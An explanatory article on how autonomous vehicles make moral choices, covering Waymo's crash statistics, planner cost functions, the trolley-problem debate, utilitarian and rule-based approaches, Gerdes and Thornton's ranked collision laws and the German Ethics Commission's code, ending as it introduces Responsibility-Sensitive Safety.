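# Rule-based, game-theoretic and virtue-ethical approaches to autonomous vehicle decisions

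## How an autonomous vehicle comes to make moral choices

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions such as a mapped district. Its software makes choices that human drivers make mostly by habit, such as how close to pass a cyclist, how long to hold up the traffic behind, and how sharply to slow for someone standing at the kerb. Each of these choices divides risk or delay among people, and the ethics of autonomous vehicles is about how the software should divide them. The usual proposal is that an AV should minimise expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Rival proposals give priority to binding or ranked rules, treat road users as players in a game, or base decisions on what a driver of good character would do.

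### Driverless services in late 2026

The best-documented operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. Las Vegas followed within two weeks, while a planned London service still had no permit, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026). Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (설, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to five existing service areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *機器人計程車全球競速* (吳, 2026), a June survey of the industry,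 reports that the Chinese company Baidu runs driverless taxis in more than ten Chinese cities and in Dubai, and that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have smaller American services.

Waymo publishes its crash record alongside a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. Nine crashes injured a cyclist, compared with a predicted 65. Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind were only 48% below the benchmark. The benchmark is based on police reports, which miss many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the any-injury figure but not in the serious-injury figure, which may therefore understate the difference.

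The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the study found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The study extends Waymo's own research, so peer review tested the method but did not provide a second set of data. However, the crash reports behind the study are public, and other researchers can check them.

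The evidence on deaths alone is thinner. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, calculated that an AV would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. Waymo's total is about 437 million kilometres, and its published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

Goodall also worried that a fall in total deaths might hide a rise among cyclists. Waymo's injury figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, however, are all far better than the benchmark. But crash counts don't measure delay. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops and sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before moving. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, as Slotkin (2026) recounts in *Why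 We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, and several cars sat with their hazard lights on while human drivers honked and cut round them. Nobody was hurt, but the cars' caution delayed other road users.

### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Most AVs have had a modular design, with separate software for each stage. For example, an AV may come up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car approaches from the other direction. At the perception stage, cameras, radar and laser range-finders locate the cyclist, the kerb, the centre line and the oncoming car, each with some margin of error. Prediction software then assigns probabilities to what the cyclist and the car will do. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but may swerve round a drain. Next the planner generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. Some pass the cyclist within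 the lane, some cross the centre line, and some stay behind the cyclist.

To select one, the planner typically discards every trajectory that breaks a constraint, a limit it may not break however large the benefit. It scores the rest with a cost function, which in a simple version looks like this:

cost = *a* × expected harm + *b* × delay + *c* × discomfort

The car follows the cheapest trajectory for a fraction of a second, takes new readings and repeats the whole cycle.

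Values enter through the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the measure of harm and the constraints. Suppose, for illustration, that passing within the lane leaves the cyclist one metre of clearance and injures the cyclist in four of every ten million encounters. Passing across the centre line leaves a metre and a half and injures the cyclist in one of every ten million, but in another one it causes a collision that injures one person in the AV and one in the oncoming car. Waiting behind the cyclist injures nobody and delays the AV by twenty seconds. The expected injuries per ten million encounters are then four, three and zero.

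If the AV considers only harm, it waits behind this cyclist and every other. It still waits if its designers treat twenty seconds of delay as equal to two ten-millionths of an injury. At five ten-millionths, the wide pass has the lowest score, at three. If the designers also give injuries to the AV's passengers triple weight, the score for the wide pass rises to five and the AV passes the cyclist at one metre instead. A minimum gap of a metre and a half would rule out that closer pass whatever its score. Sensor readings cannot determine which of these settings is right.

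Other systems replace some or all of the stages with a learned policy, a function that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected AVs to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the vehicle cannot observe the full state of the world, so it maintains a belief, a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. The policy maps beliefs to actions, and training improves it by rewarding good results, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. Behind the cyclist, such a system might learn to wait two seconds and watch for a wobble, because the extra information makes it safer to pass afterwards. Roff argues that the moral decisions are in the reward, because engineers have to specify what counts as a good result before the system can learn to achieve it.

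In imitation learning, the system instead learns to reproduce recorded human driving, including the values reflected in it. Himmelreich (2018) warned in *Never Mind the Trolley* that this driving is a poor model in some respects, because drivers' willingness to yield varies by region and tends to discriminate by pedestrians' age, race and income. Similarly, an AV that learned from the average driver how much room to leave when passing cyclists would also adopt the weight that driver gives to their safety.

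### Unavoidable collisions and everyday conflicts

Keeling (2019) observes in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that writers on AV ethics have two kinds of situation in mind. In an unavoidable-collision dilemma, every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone. For example, a bus swerves into the AV's lane on a bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. In an everyday driving conflict, road users compete for space, time or safety, as when the car must decide how wide a gap to leave a cyclist, or how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may step out.

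Himmelreich gives two reasons why even small, everyday conflicts need a theory. First, people can act on the advice to slow down without spelling it out, but a programmer has to specify how much, at what distance, and with what allowance for the car behind. Second, one driver's habits make little difference overall, but an AV's behaviour at a crossing is repeated by every vehicle with the same software at every crossing. On the invented figures above, a fleet that made half a million close passes a week would injure about ten cyclists a year on average, although no single pass would look reckless.

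American courts relate damages to the income that a victim's dependants lose, so a manufacturer that wanted to even out its liability would have a commercial reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. Himmelreich considers this a moral problem that no crash dilemma would reveal.

### The trolley problem and the dispute over it

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and it will kill five workmen unless the driver steers it on to another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, although the numbers are the same. The trolley problem is to find a principle that explains the difference. In the autonomous vehicle version, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car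 must either run the person over or hit the wall and kill its passenger. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends judge that such cases have dominated public and academic discussion. The Moral Machine experiment put variants of them to millions of people online.

Himmelreich doubts that trolley cases occur on real roads. In such a case, no manoeuvre can avoid a collision, yet the vehicle still has enough control to choose whom it hits. If the vehicle's systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If everything works and a pedestrian steps out, a slow car can choose to hit a wall instead, but that would probably only injure the passenger, so the two harms would not be comparable. A car moving fast enough to kill its passenger may have no time to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a worry that depends on engineering facts, and rejects the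 simpler complaint that trolley cases are rare, since rare cases happen over enough miles.

Critics are more concerned that trolley cases leave out uncertainty. Goodall calls the trolley problem fairly straightforward compared with driving, because it involves a single decision with known consequences, while a vehicle is unsure even of its surroundings. Himmelreich adds that principles for choosing between certain outcomes may not apply to risky ones, and that intuitions about strange cases are weak evidence. He also thinks trolley cases elicit one person's moral judgment, when a society whose members disagree needs a political compromise.

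Keeling defends trolley cases by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases even though no gas is ideal. In the same way, the cases isolate the features that make an act right or wrong. In one of Keeling's own, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The AV can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling assumes that the AV is permitted to brake, and infers that harm cannot be all that matters and that doing harm must differ morally from allowing it. A convinced utilitarian can reply that the AV should hit the motorcyclist, so the case shows what utilitarianism requires without refuting it.

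To the objection from uncertainty Keeling answers with the standard formula for choice under risk. The AV should pick the action *a* that maximises

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is its degree of belief that ωᵢ is the actual state of the world, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome of doing *a* in that state. Trolley cases help to fix *u*, and the probabilities come in afterwards. This works well for moral views that fit the formula. A flat prohibition on killing fits it badly. When death is certain the prohibition rules the act out, but it cannot rule out every one-in-ten-million chance of death without ending driving altogether, and no trolley case shows where between the two the line should fall.

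Himmelreich and Keeling disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich accepts that trolley cases have theoretical uses. Keeling concedes that they cannot serve as the input to a crash algorithm, because an AV will not know how many people are involved or each person's chance of survival. Keeling also agrees that the public must be able to accept an AV's values, but adds that public acceptance would not make an immoral principle right. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still described the value of comparing AV accidents to trolley cases as controversial among philosophers.

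### What makes a decision right, and how a vehicle computes it

Machine ethics is the attempt to build artificial agents that behave morally. Goodall divides the work into stating a society's values across many situations and translating them into terms a computer can apply without human common sense. An early program called Jeremy multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each effect of an act. Its successor, W.D., scored acts against a list of duties and calibrated the scores using expert judgements on test cases.

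Views on how an AV should choose fall into four main families. Utilitarians hold that the right manoeuvre is the one with the best expected consequences, which on the road usually means the least expected harm. Some apply this test to each decision, while others apply it to the rules that decisions should follow.

Rule-based approaches hold that some manoeuvres are wrong even when they would reduce total harm. The rules may be absolute constraints or ranked by priority, as in a rulebook.

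Game-theoretic approaches start from the fact that other people respond to what the autonomous vehicle does. A pedestrian who knows that the car will always stop may step out in front of it, so the planner has to account for that response when choosing an action.

A virtue-ethical approach bases decisions on what a driver of good character and practical wisdom would do. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) applies this approach to everyday coordination, where a good decision depends on context and experience.

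These four do not all answer the same question. Keeling distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of arriving at a right act. A utilitarian may believe that only consequences make acts right and still want drivers or cars to follow fixed rules, because case-by-case calculation goes wrong too often. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that anyone who judges acts by their consequences should favour a decision procedure dominated by rules. However, he finds it awkward to recommend rules in practice while denying that they play any part in what makes an act right.

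Game theory mainly supplies a procedure for making decisions, not a moral standard. Its payoffs are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player, whether that is measured in a passenger's saved minutes or in everyone's safety. Cost functions are just as flexible. Gibea and Uszkai pair them with utilitarianism, and pair constraints with duty-based ethics. These pairings are natural but not necessary, because Keeling's *u* can assign a worse value to killing someone than to letting someone die. An AV that minimises a cost is therefore not necessarily utilitarian. Imitation learning has no moral standard of its own either, and Gibea and Uszkai want an ethical framework to guide it.

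Two manufacturers might both program their cars to leave at least a metre and a half beside cyclists, one because it expects the rule to prevent the most injuries and the other because it thinks cyclists have a right to that much room. Their cars would initially drive identically. But if someone showed that a smaller gap injured fewer people in total by keeping cars away from oncoming traffic, only the first manufacturer would have a reason to change the rule.

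## Minimising expected harm, case by case or through rules

A manufacturer is reasoning as a utilitarian if it has its AVs leave cyclists a gap of a metre and a half because that distance prevents the most injuries. On this view, an injury counts the same whoever suffers it. The argument for it is that if AVs follow some other principle and expected injuries rise as a result, more people are injured over millions of trips, and whoever chose the principle owes them a reason.

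Utilitarianism also suits machines. It applies to every situation, from a crash to a late lane change, and an essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a computer would make the calculations more reliably and impartially than a person could. Many people seem to share the intuition behind it. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a virtual-reality car that had to hit someone in one of two lanes. With one adult in one lane and two in the other, only seven drivers hit the two.

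Those drivers had to choose, however, whereas a later survey by Bigman and Gray let people answer that the car should favour neither group. As Hölzer (2025) interprets the data in *Enter Technico*, 81.6% gave that answer and only 17.9% still preferred to save more lives. A utilitarian can reply that popularity does not make a principle right, but by that reasoning the virtual-reality result does not support utilitarianism either.

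### From a formula to a cost function

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes the expected harm of a trajectory X as

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, s(x) is the severity of an outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that trajectory. When the bus swerves towards the AV on the bridge, Goodall's AV can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which causes a severe crash unless the bus swings back. Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4. Squeezing past then beats the head-on crash only if the bus has more than a 60% chance of swinging back. Goodall thinks this unlikely for a bus that has already drifted so far, so the AV should hit the bus.

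Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner on the same idea. A neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a spread of probabilities. From this the planner calculates the probability *p* of a collision at each moment of each candidate trajectory. It then estimates the harm *H* to each party on a scale from 0 to 1. The main input is the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes:

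Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed

Here m_A and m_B are the two parties' masses. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. A curve fitted to American crash records converts that change, together with the area of impact, into the probability of a serious injury. The risk *R* to a road user is the highest value of *p* × *H* along the trajectory, and the utilitarian part of the cost function is the average over all *n* road users:

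J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The planner adds the usual penalties for lost time and discomfort, but it has a maximum acceptable risk. When no trajectory stays below that limit, the planner drops those penalties and chooses a trajectory by risk alone.

### Slowing down for a bus stop

The formula matters more in ordinary driving than on the bridge. Suppose an AV can drive the 125 metres around a stopped bus at 50 km/h or at 30. The lower speed takes six seconds longer. If the AV hits a child who runs out, the child's chance of dying is 0.4 at 50 km/h and 0.1 at 30. If a life is valued at $10 million and time at $18 an hour, the six seconds are worth 3 cents. Which speed has the lower expected cost then depends on how often such collisions happen.

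| Collisions per pass | Expected cost at 50 km/h | Expected cost at 30 km/h | Cheaper speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $4.00 | $1.03 | 30 km/h |
| One in 100 million | 4 cents | 4 cents | Equal |
| One in a billion | 0.4 cents | 3.1 cents | 50 km/h |

If one pass in a million ends in a collision, slowing down prevents $3 of expected harm and costs 3 cents of time. If only one in a billion does, slowing prevents 0.3 cents of harm, so the AV should keep to 50. These invented figures omit the fact that a slower car also stops sooner and hits fewer children, which strengthens the case for slowing. They also omit other people's delay. With four single-occupant cars queuing behind the AV, the time would cost 15 cents.

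An act utilitarian would have the AV repeat this calculation at every bus stop, using whatever it can observe. The AV would slow down outside a school at half past three, but probably not on an empty road at three in the morning.

### From single decisions to rules

A rule utilitarian asks instead which rule would have the best results if every AV followed it. One candidate is to pass every stopped bus at 30 km/h, which wastes time at safe stops but protects against mistaking a dangerous stop for a safe one. Suppose one stop in ten is dangerous, with one collision per million passes, and the other nine have one per billion. Compared with never slowing down, an AV that slowed only at the dangerous stops, recognising every one, would gain $2.97 per ten buses passed, while an AV that slowed at every stop would gain $2.73. The simple rule would do better if the first AV mistook more than about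 one dangerous stop in twelve for a safe one.

Rules also make a car easier to predict and check. Drivers behind an AV can learn that it always slows down for buses, and a regulator can measure its speed. Probability estimates are harder to inspect. Goodall points out that manufacturers have an incentive to protect their own passengers first and could hide this preference in a complicated neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

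### Bauer's two-level machine

Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, proposes a machine that uses both methods. The design follows the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which people live by everyday rules and calculate consequences only when the rules are not enough. Bauer's machine starts with a set of rules. If none of them settles a case, and the machine has enough time and information, a utility calculator works out the best action. The machine then stores the result as a new rule.

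Bauer presents this as a rival to Howard and Muntean's virtue-based agent, which learns dispositions from moral examples. The argument depends on treating a virtue as a disposition with a rule-like form: "given stimulus S, in conditions C, take action A". For example, a considerate driver might be disposed to slow to 30 km/h on seeing a stopped bus, in conditions where a child could be behind it. Bauer argues that a machine with enough such rules has something like a character, and that it acquires new dispositions as it learns. Unlike the virtue-based agent, it also has a single principle that justifies its rules and settles conflicts between them.

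The argument works well for familiar situations, where a stored rule can be as quick and steady as a good habit, but less well for the conditions C. Much of a good driver's skill lies in recognising that a child could be about to appear, and the rule presupposes that recognition. An experienced driver who sees a football roll out from behind a parked van slows down, even though there is no bus. Bauer's calculator could reach the same decision only if the machine had first identified the football as relevant.

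The order of the two levels causes a further difficulty. The machine calculates only when its rules give no answer, so if it had once worked out that it need not slow down at a quiet stop, it would still pass at 50 km/h after a school opened next door. A person of good judgement would revise the habit. Bauer discusses a version by Lucas and Comstock that calculates first and falls back on rules when time is short. That version would take the new school into account but lose much of the predictability that made rules attractive.

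The form of the rules is not specifically utilitarian either, since a machine that took its rules from a list of duties would have dispositions of the same form. Bauer therefore shows that rules can imitate settled habits, but not that they can replace the judgement behind those habits or that they should come from a utility calculation. The objection that machines lack a virtuous person's feelings supports neither side, since Howard and Muntean also aim only to simulate virtue.

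### Putting different harms on one scale

Goodall considers severity the morally hardest part of the formula, because it reduces death, injury and damage to one number. If the unit were money, the obvious choice, a car that minimised repair bills would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Utilitarians also disagree about the unit. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, discuss numerous "free variables" on which intuitions conflict. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used three utilitarian measures: all lives, human lives, and years of human life. They assumed a life expectancy of 85, and ages of 10 for children and 60 for elderly people. On those assumptions, a car that counted lives would save two elderly people rather than one child, while a car that counted years would save the child, who has 75 years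 left against their combined 50.

Even injuries alone are hard to predict. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) studies automatic braking at junctions with blocked views. It covers only crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, because estimating injuries in arbitrary crashes is so complex. Geisslinger and colleagues simplify the problem by leaving out property damage, age and gender, and by not ranking death against lifelong disability.

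Utilitarians reply that traffic already involves such comparisons. Geisslinger and colleagues note that an urban speed limit implicitly weighs risk against the flow of traffic. Stating the weights explicitly at least allows people to argue about them.

Some people will object to adding up short delays and weighing the total against a child's life. At one collision per billion passes, slowing down for buses would save one child for every 5.6 million hours of delay, spread over about three billion passes. At the $10 million valuation, that is too much delay to justify slowing down. Raising the valuation will not satisfy someone who thinks that no number of six-second delays can outweigh a child's death. But that person has to explain why the AV may pass the bus at 30 km/h when 10 km/h would be even safer.

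### Probabilities in the last second

Estimates are least reliable just before a crash. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, places hazards in a vehicle's path with varying amounts of warning. With half a second's warning, emergency braking could not prevent a collision in 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another. With longer warnings, braking was always enough.

Hölzer argues that an AV in such a position cannot predict the results of swerving, because other people may react unexpectedly and the ground beside the road may be rough. The AV should therefore brake by default. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, cites UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking, the car would hit nobody else, and no vehicle in the next lane would be forced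 to brake unmanageably hard. A rule utilitarian can accept this, because rules like braking by default have good results when case-by-case estimates are poor.

Engineers are also improving the estimates. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, cover each vehicle's outline with overlapping circles so that expected severity can be calculated quickly enough for use during driving. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle, so the method tends to overestimate risk. This is a safe error when the planner compares a manoeuvre with a fixed limit, but it can lead the planner to choose the worse of two manoeuvres if the better one's risk is overestimated by more.

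Slowing down at a bus stop avoids a last-second decision, but whether it is the better choice depends on the collision rate, which is also uncertain. In the example, slowing down is better only if the rate exceeds one collision per hundred million passes. An operator would need hundreds of millions of passes to measure so low a rate directly, and would otherwise have to infer it from near misses or simulations.

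### Who bears the risk

Total expected harm does not show who would suffer it. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* objects that act utilitarianism can justify violating one person's rights for a greater net good. It can also conflict with what people deserve for their past behaviour. In Goodall's example, a car minimising expected harm hits a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who is not.

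In ordinary traffic, though, weighing everyone's harm equally tends to protect vulnerable people, because they suffer most in a collision. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with three planners. One minimised the AV's own risk, another minimised other road users' risk, and the third weighted both equally. Compared with minimising only the AV's risk, equal weighting raised the AV's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only other road users' risk produced the highest overall risk. The simulated road users did not react to the AV, so the results may differ in real traffic.

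Geisslinger and colleagues' planner considers average risk, but adds a cost for unequal risks and a maximin cost for the greatest possible harm to anyone. It also gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the planner without the responsibility term exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much lower peak risks than a selfish planner did, with similar risk to the AV.

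However, the inequality term can make the planner prefer a worse outcome. Suppose two people face risks of one and three in ten million. The average is two and the difference is two, so with the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used, they add up to four. If the first person's risk rises to three, the average is three and the difference is zero, so the total falls to three. If the other terms are unchanged, the planner would prefer the second situation, even though it raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's.

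A utilitarian would leave that term out and deal with unfairness through rules. If AVs generally steered towards the best-protected people, for instance, fewer people would buy protection. But this approach protects people from unfair treatment only when that treatment has bad results overall. If total expected harm is lowest when one person bears a large risk, that person has no utilitarian ground for complaint.

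### Exceptions and the collapse into act utilitarianism

Suppose an AV follows the rule of passing every stopped bus at 30 km/h, and comes to a bus behind a high fence, where slowing down would do no good. A rule with an exception for fenced-off buses has better results, so a rule utilitarian should adopt it. The same reasoning supports the next exception and the one after that, until the rule amounts to slowing down whenever this has the best expected consequences. Rule utilitarianism has then collapsed into act utilitarianism. If rule utilitarians refuse the exceptions, they require the AV to follow the rule even when they know it does more harm than good, which is odd given that they value rules for their results.

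The usual reply is that people have to learn rules and remember them under pressure, so simple rules work better for a whole society than rules with a thousand exceptions. This reply is less convincing for machines, since a fleet can receive a thousand exceptions in one software update. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that the right way to make decisions depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should use different procedures from people.

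The argument from mistakes also weakens if the AV takes its own error rate into account. Suppose the AV in the earlier example, which has to tell dangerous stops from safe ones, misses one dangerous stop in ten. It can then calculate that about one in ninety of the stops that look safe is dangerous. Slowing down at a stop that looks safe therefore has an expected benefit of 3.6 cents and costs 3 cents of time, so the AV will slow down for every bus even without the rule.

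The remaining reasons for simple rules concern other people. Pedestrians cannot learn a thousand exceptions even if cars can, and regulators would struggle to test them. Hooker objects to two-level designs on related grounds, arguing that people would lose confidence in the rules if a calculator settled conflicts between them. Bauer replies that the calculator could increase confidence by settling those conflicts definitively. That may be true for engineers who can inspect the calculation, but a pedestrian sees only whether the car slows down. An act utilitarian can count the predictability of simple rules as another good consequence. A utilitarian manufacturer would then keep such rules where people outside the car rely on them, as at crossings and bus stops, but would have little reason to keep them elsewhere.

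## Duties and ranked rules

Deontological ethics, the ethics of duty, treats some rules as binding even when breaking them would do more good, whereas a utilitarian manufacturer keeps a rule only for its results. An AV built on deontological ethics can still trade delay against discomfort, but it may not, for example, steer on to the pavement and hit one pedestrian to avoid hitting two people in the road.

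### Why a duty might override a larger benefit

The main argument is that people deserve respect, which in Kant's ethics rules out treating anyone merely as a means to other people's ends. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that doing so would turn the innocent passengers into instruments for rescuing others. The objection to sacrificing the pedestrian on the pavement is at least as strong, because the pedestrian would have been safe if the car had stayed on the road, whereas the passengers would probably have died anyway.

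A utilitarian can reply that the two people in the road deserve respect too. Defenders of duties answer that the car would harm the pedestrian by swerving, but would only allow harm to the people in the road by staying in its lane. This distinction is less clear for a machine than for a startled driver, because an engineer decides months in advance both when the car will steer and when it will stay in its lane.

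A second argument is about equal treatment. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend Goodall's helmet example to cars, arguing that if AVs aim for the vehicle that can best withstand a crash, people who paid for a safer car lose the benefit. A fixed minimum gap, by contrast, gives every cyclist the same room.

Like a rule utilitarian's rules, duties also make a car's behaviour predictable, and they make liability clearer. After a crash, a court can establish whether the car left a metre and a half of clearance without reconstructing its probability estimates and weights. But a rule utilitarian can cite these practical benefits too. Only the arguments from respect and equal treatment give a reason to keep a rule that no longer has the best results.

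### Gerdes and Thornton's laws

Gerdes and Thornton, two engineers at Stanford, wanted to express such duties in terms a vehicle controller could use. They started from optimal control, which chooses steering, throttle and brake commands that minimise a cost. For a car that should follow a path smoothly, the cost might be

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is the predicted distance from the path at point i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at step j. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler and lets the car stray further from the path. Like Gibea and Uszkai, Gerdes and Thornton pair this kind of weighing with consequentialism, and constraints with duties. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Gerdes has likened such duties to the Ten Commandments, because they state what a vehicle should not do.

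An engineer could express a duty as a very large cost, for example by making a collision a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton object that costs differing by orders of magnitude can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres. They also argue that such costs misrepresent the priority, since the car should avoid a pedestrian however abrupt the steering has to be. If the duty is expressed as a constraint instead, the car avoids every collision that some available combination of steering and braking would prevent.

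The constraints follow an order modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The AV should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would break the first law.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would break either of the first two.

These laws refer to collisions instead of harm because a car can classify an object as a cyclist more reliably than it can predict the cyclist's injuries. Followed strictly, the laws would require an AV to crash head-on into a car at 80 km/h to avoid brushing a cyclist at 5 km/h. A similar conflict arose in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road (cited in Wongpiromsarn, 2026, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*). Gerdes and Thornton accept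 that their laws will sometimes produce worse outcomes, but they think society might tolerate this in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every law. Gerdes and Thornton handle these cases with soft constraints, which the planner may break only when it has no alternative, and then at a very high penalty. Breaking a higher law carries a larger penalty. The car therefore compares penalties only when it cannot fulfil all its duties.

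Traffic law could be a fourth law ranked below the other three, but Gerdes and Thornton doubt that it should be a constraint at all. Drivers roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles. Google programmed its early cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car approaching an obstacle that blocked one lane of a two-lane road. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and also blocked the lane. When they made the boundaries soft constraints, the car passed on the left if overtaking was legal there and nothing was coming, or used the shoulder if the opposite lane was too dangerous.

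Gerdes and Thornton's list has no counterpart to Asimov's law that robots must obey human orders. Yet all the test vehicles that they knew of had an emergency button that returned control to the driver, which in effect ranked the driver above every law. They question whether a car that predicts a collision should hand control to someone who may not have been watching the road.

### The German ethics code

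The German government's Ethics Commission, appointed in 2016, published twenty rules for automated driving in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under these rules, protecting individuals takes precedence over utilitarian considerations, although the state should license AVs only if they do less harm than human drivers.

When a collision is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This rule excludes the years-of-life measure in Kuilman and colleagues' study. Those who help create a traffic risk also may not sacrifice uninvolved people. This protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but it is less clear whether a cyclist on the road counts as uninvolved.

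The code also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The Commission reconciles these apparently conflicting statements by separating the writing of a program from the decision a car makes when it faces particular people. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Once a car faces particular people, it may not kill one person to save several others.

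Suppose everyone's yearly risk of dying on the road is five in a million. A new program that lowered it to four for everyone would pass the Commission's test. A program that lowered the risk to one in a million for car passengers but raised it to six for cyclists would fail, even if it saved more lives overall, because cyclists would have no reason to accept it. Taken literally, though, the test is too strict. A program that made passengers safer and left cyclists as safe as before would also fail, because it would not reduce everyone's risk equally. Requiring only that nobody's risk rise would avoid this problem.

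The Commission could not fully agree on how an AV should choose between people who are all already in imminent danger, and it recommended further study. If a skidding car can still steer to hit two members of a group instead of four, it seems reasonable to demand the fewest deaths. The members did agree that nobody has to sacrifice their own life for others, so an AV need not drive its passenger off a cliff to save children in the road.

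The Commission doubted that anyone could program a car to resolve real dilemmas beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame. A court decides on blame afterwards, in light of the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand what the car will do. The Commission therefore treated liability for collision-avoidance systems like liability for airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to make the product safe.

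### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The Commission also wanted cars to drive defensively enough that dilemmas rarely arise. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns that aim into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye as a minimum standard that regulators could check (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). An RSS car is supposed never to cause a crash, although no car can be guaranteed never to be in one, since another driver may hit it while it is stopped at a red light.

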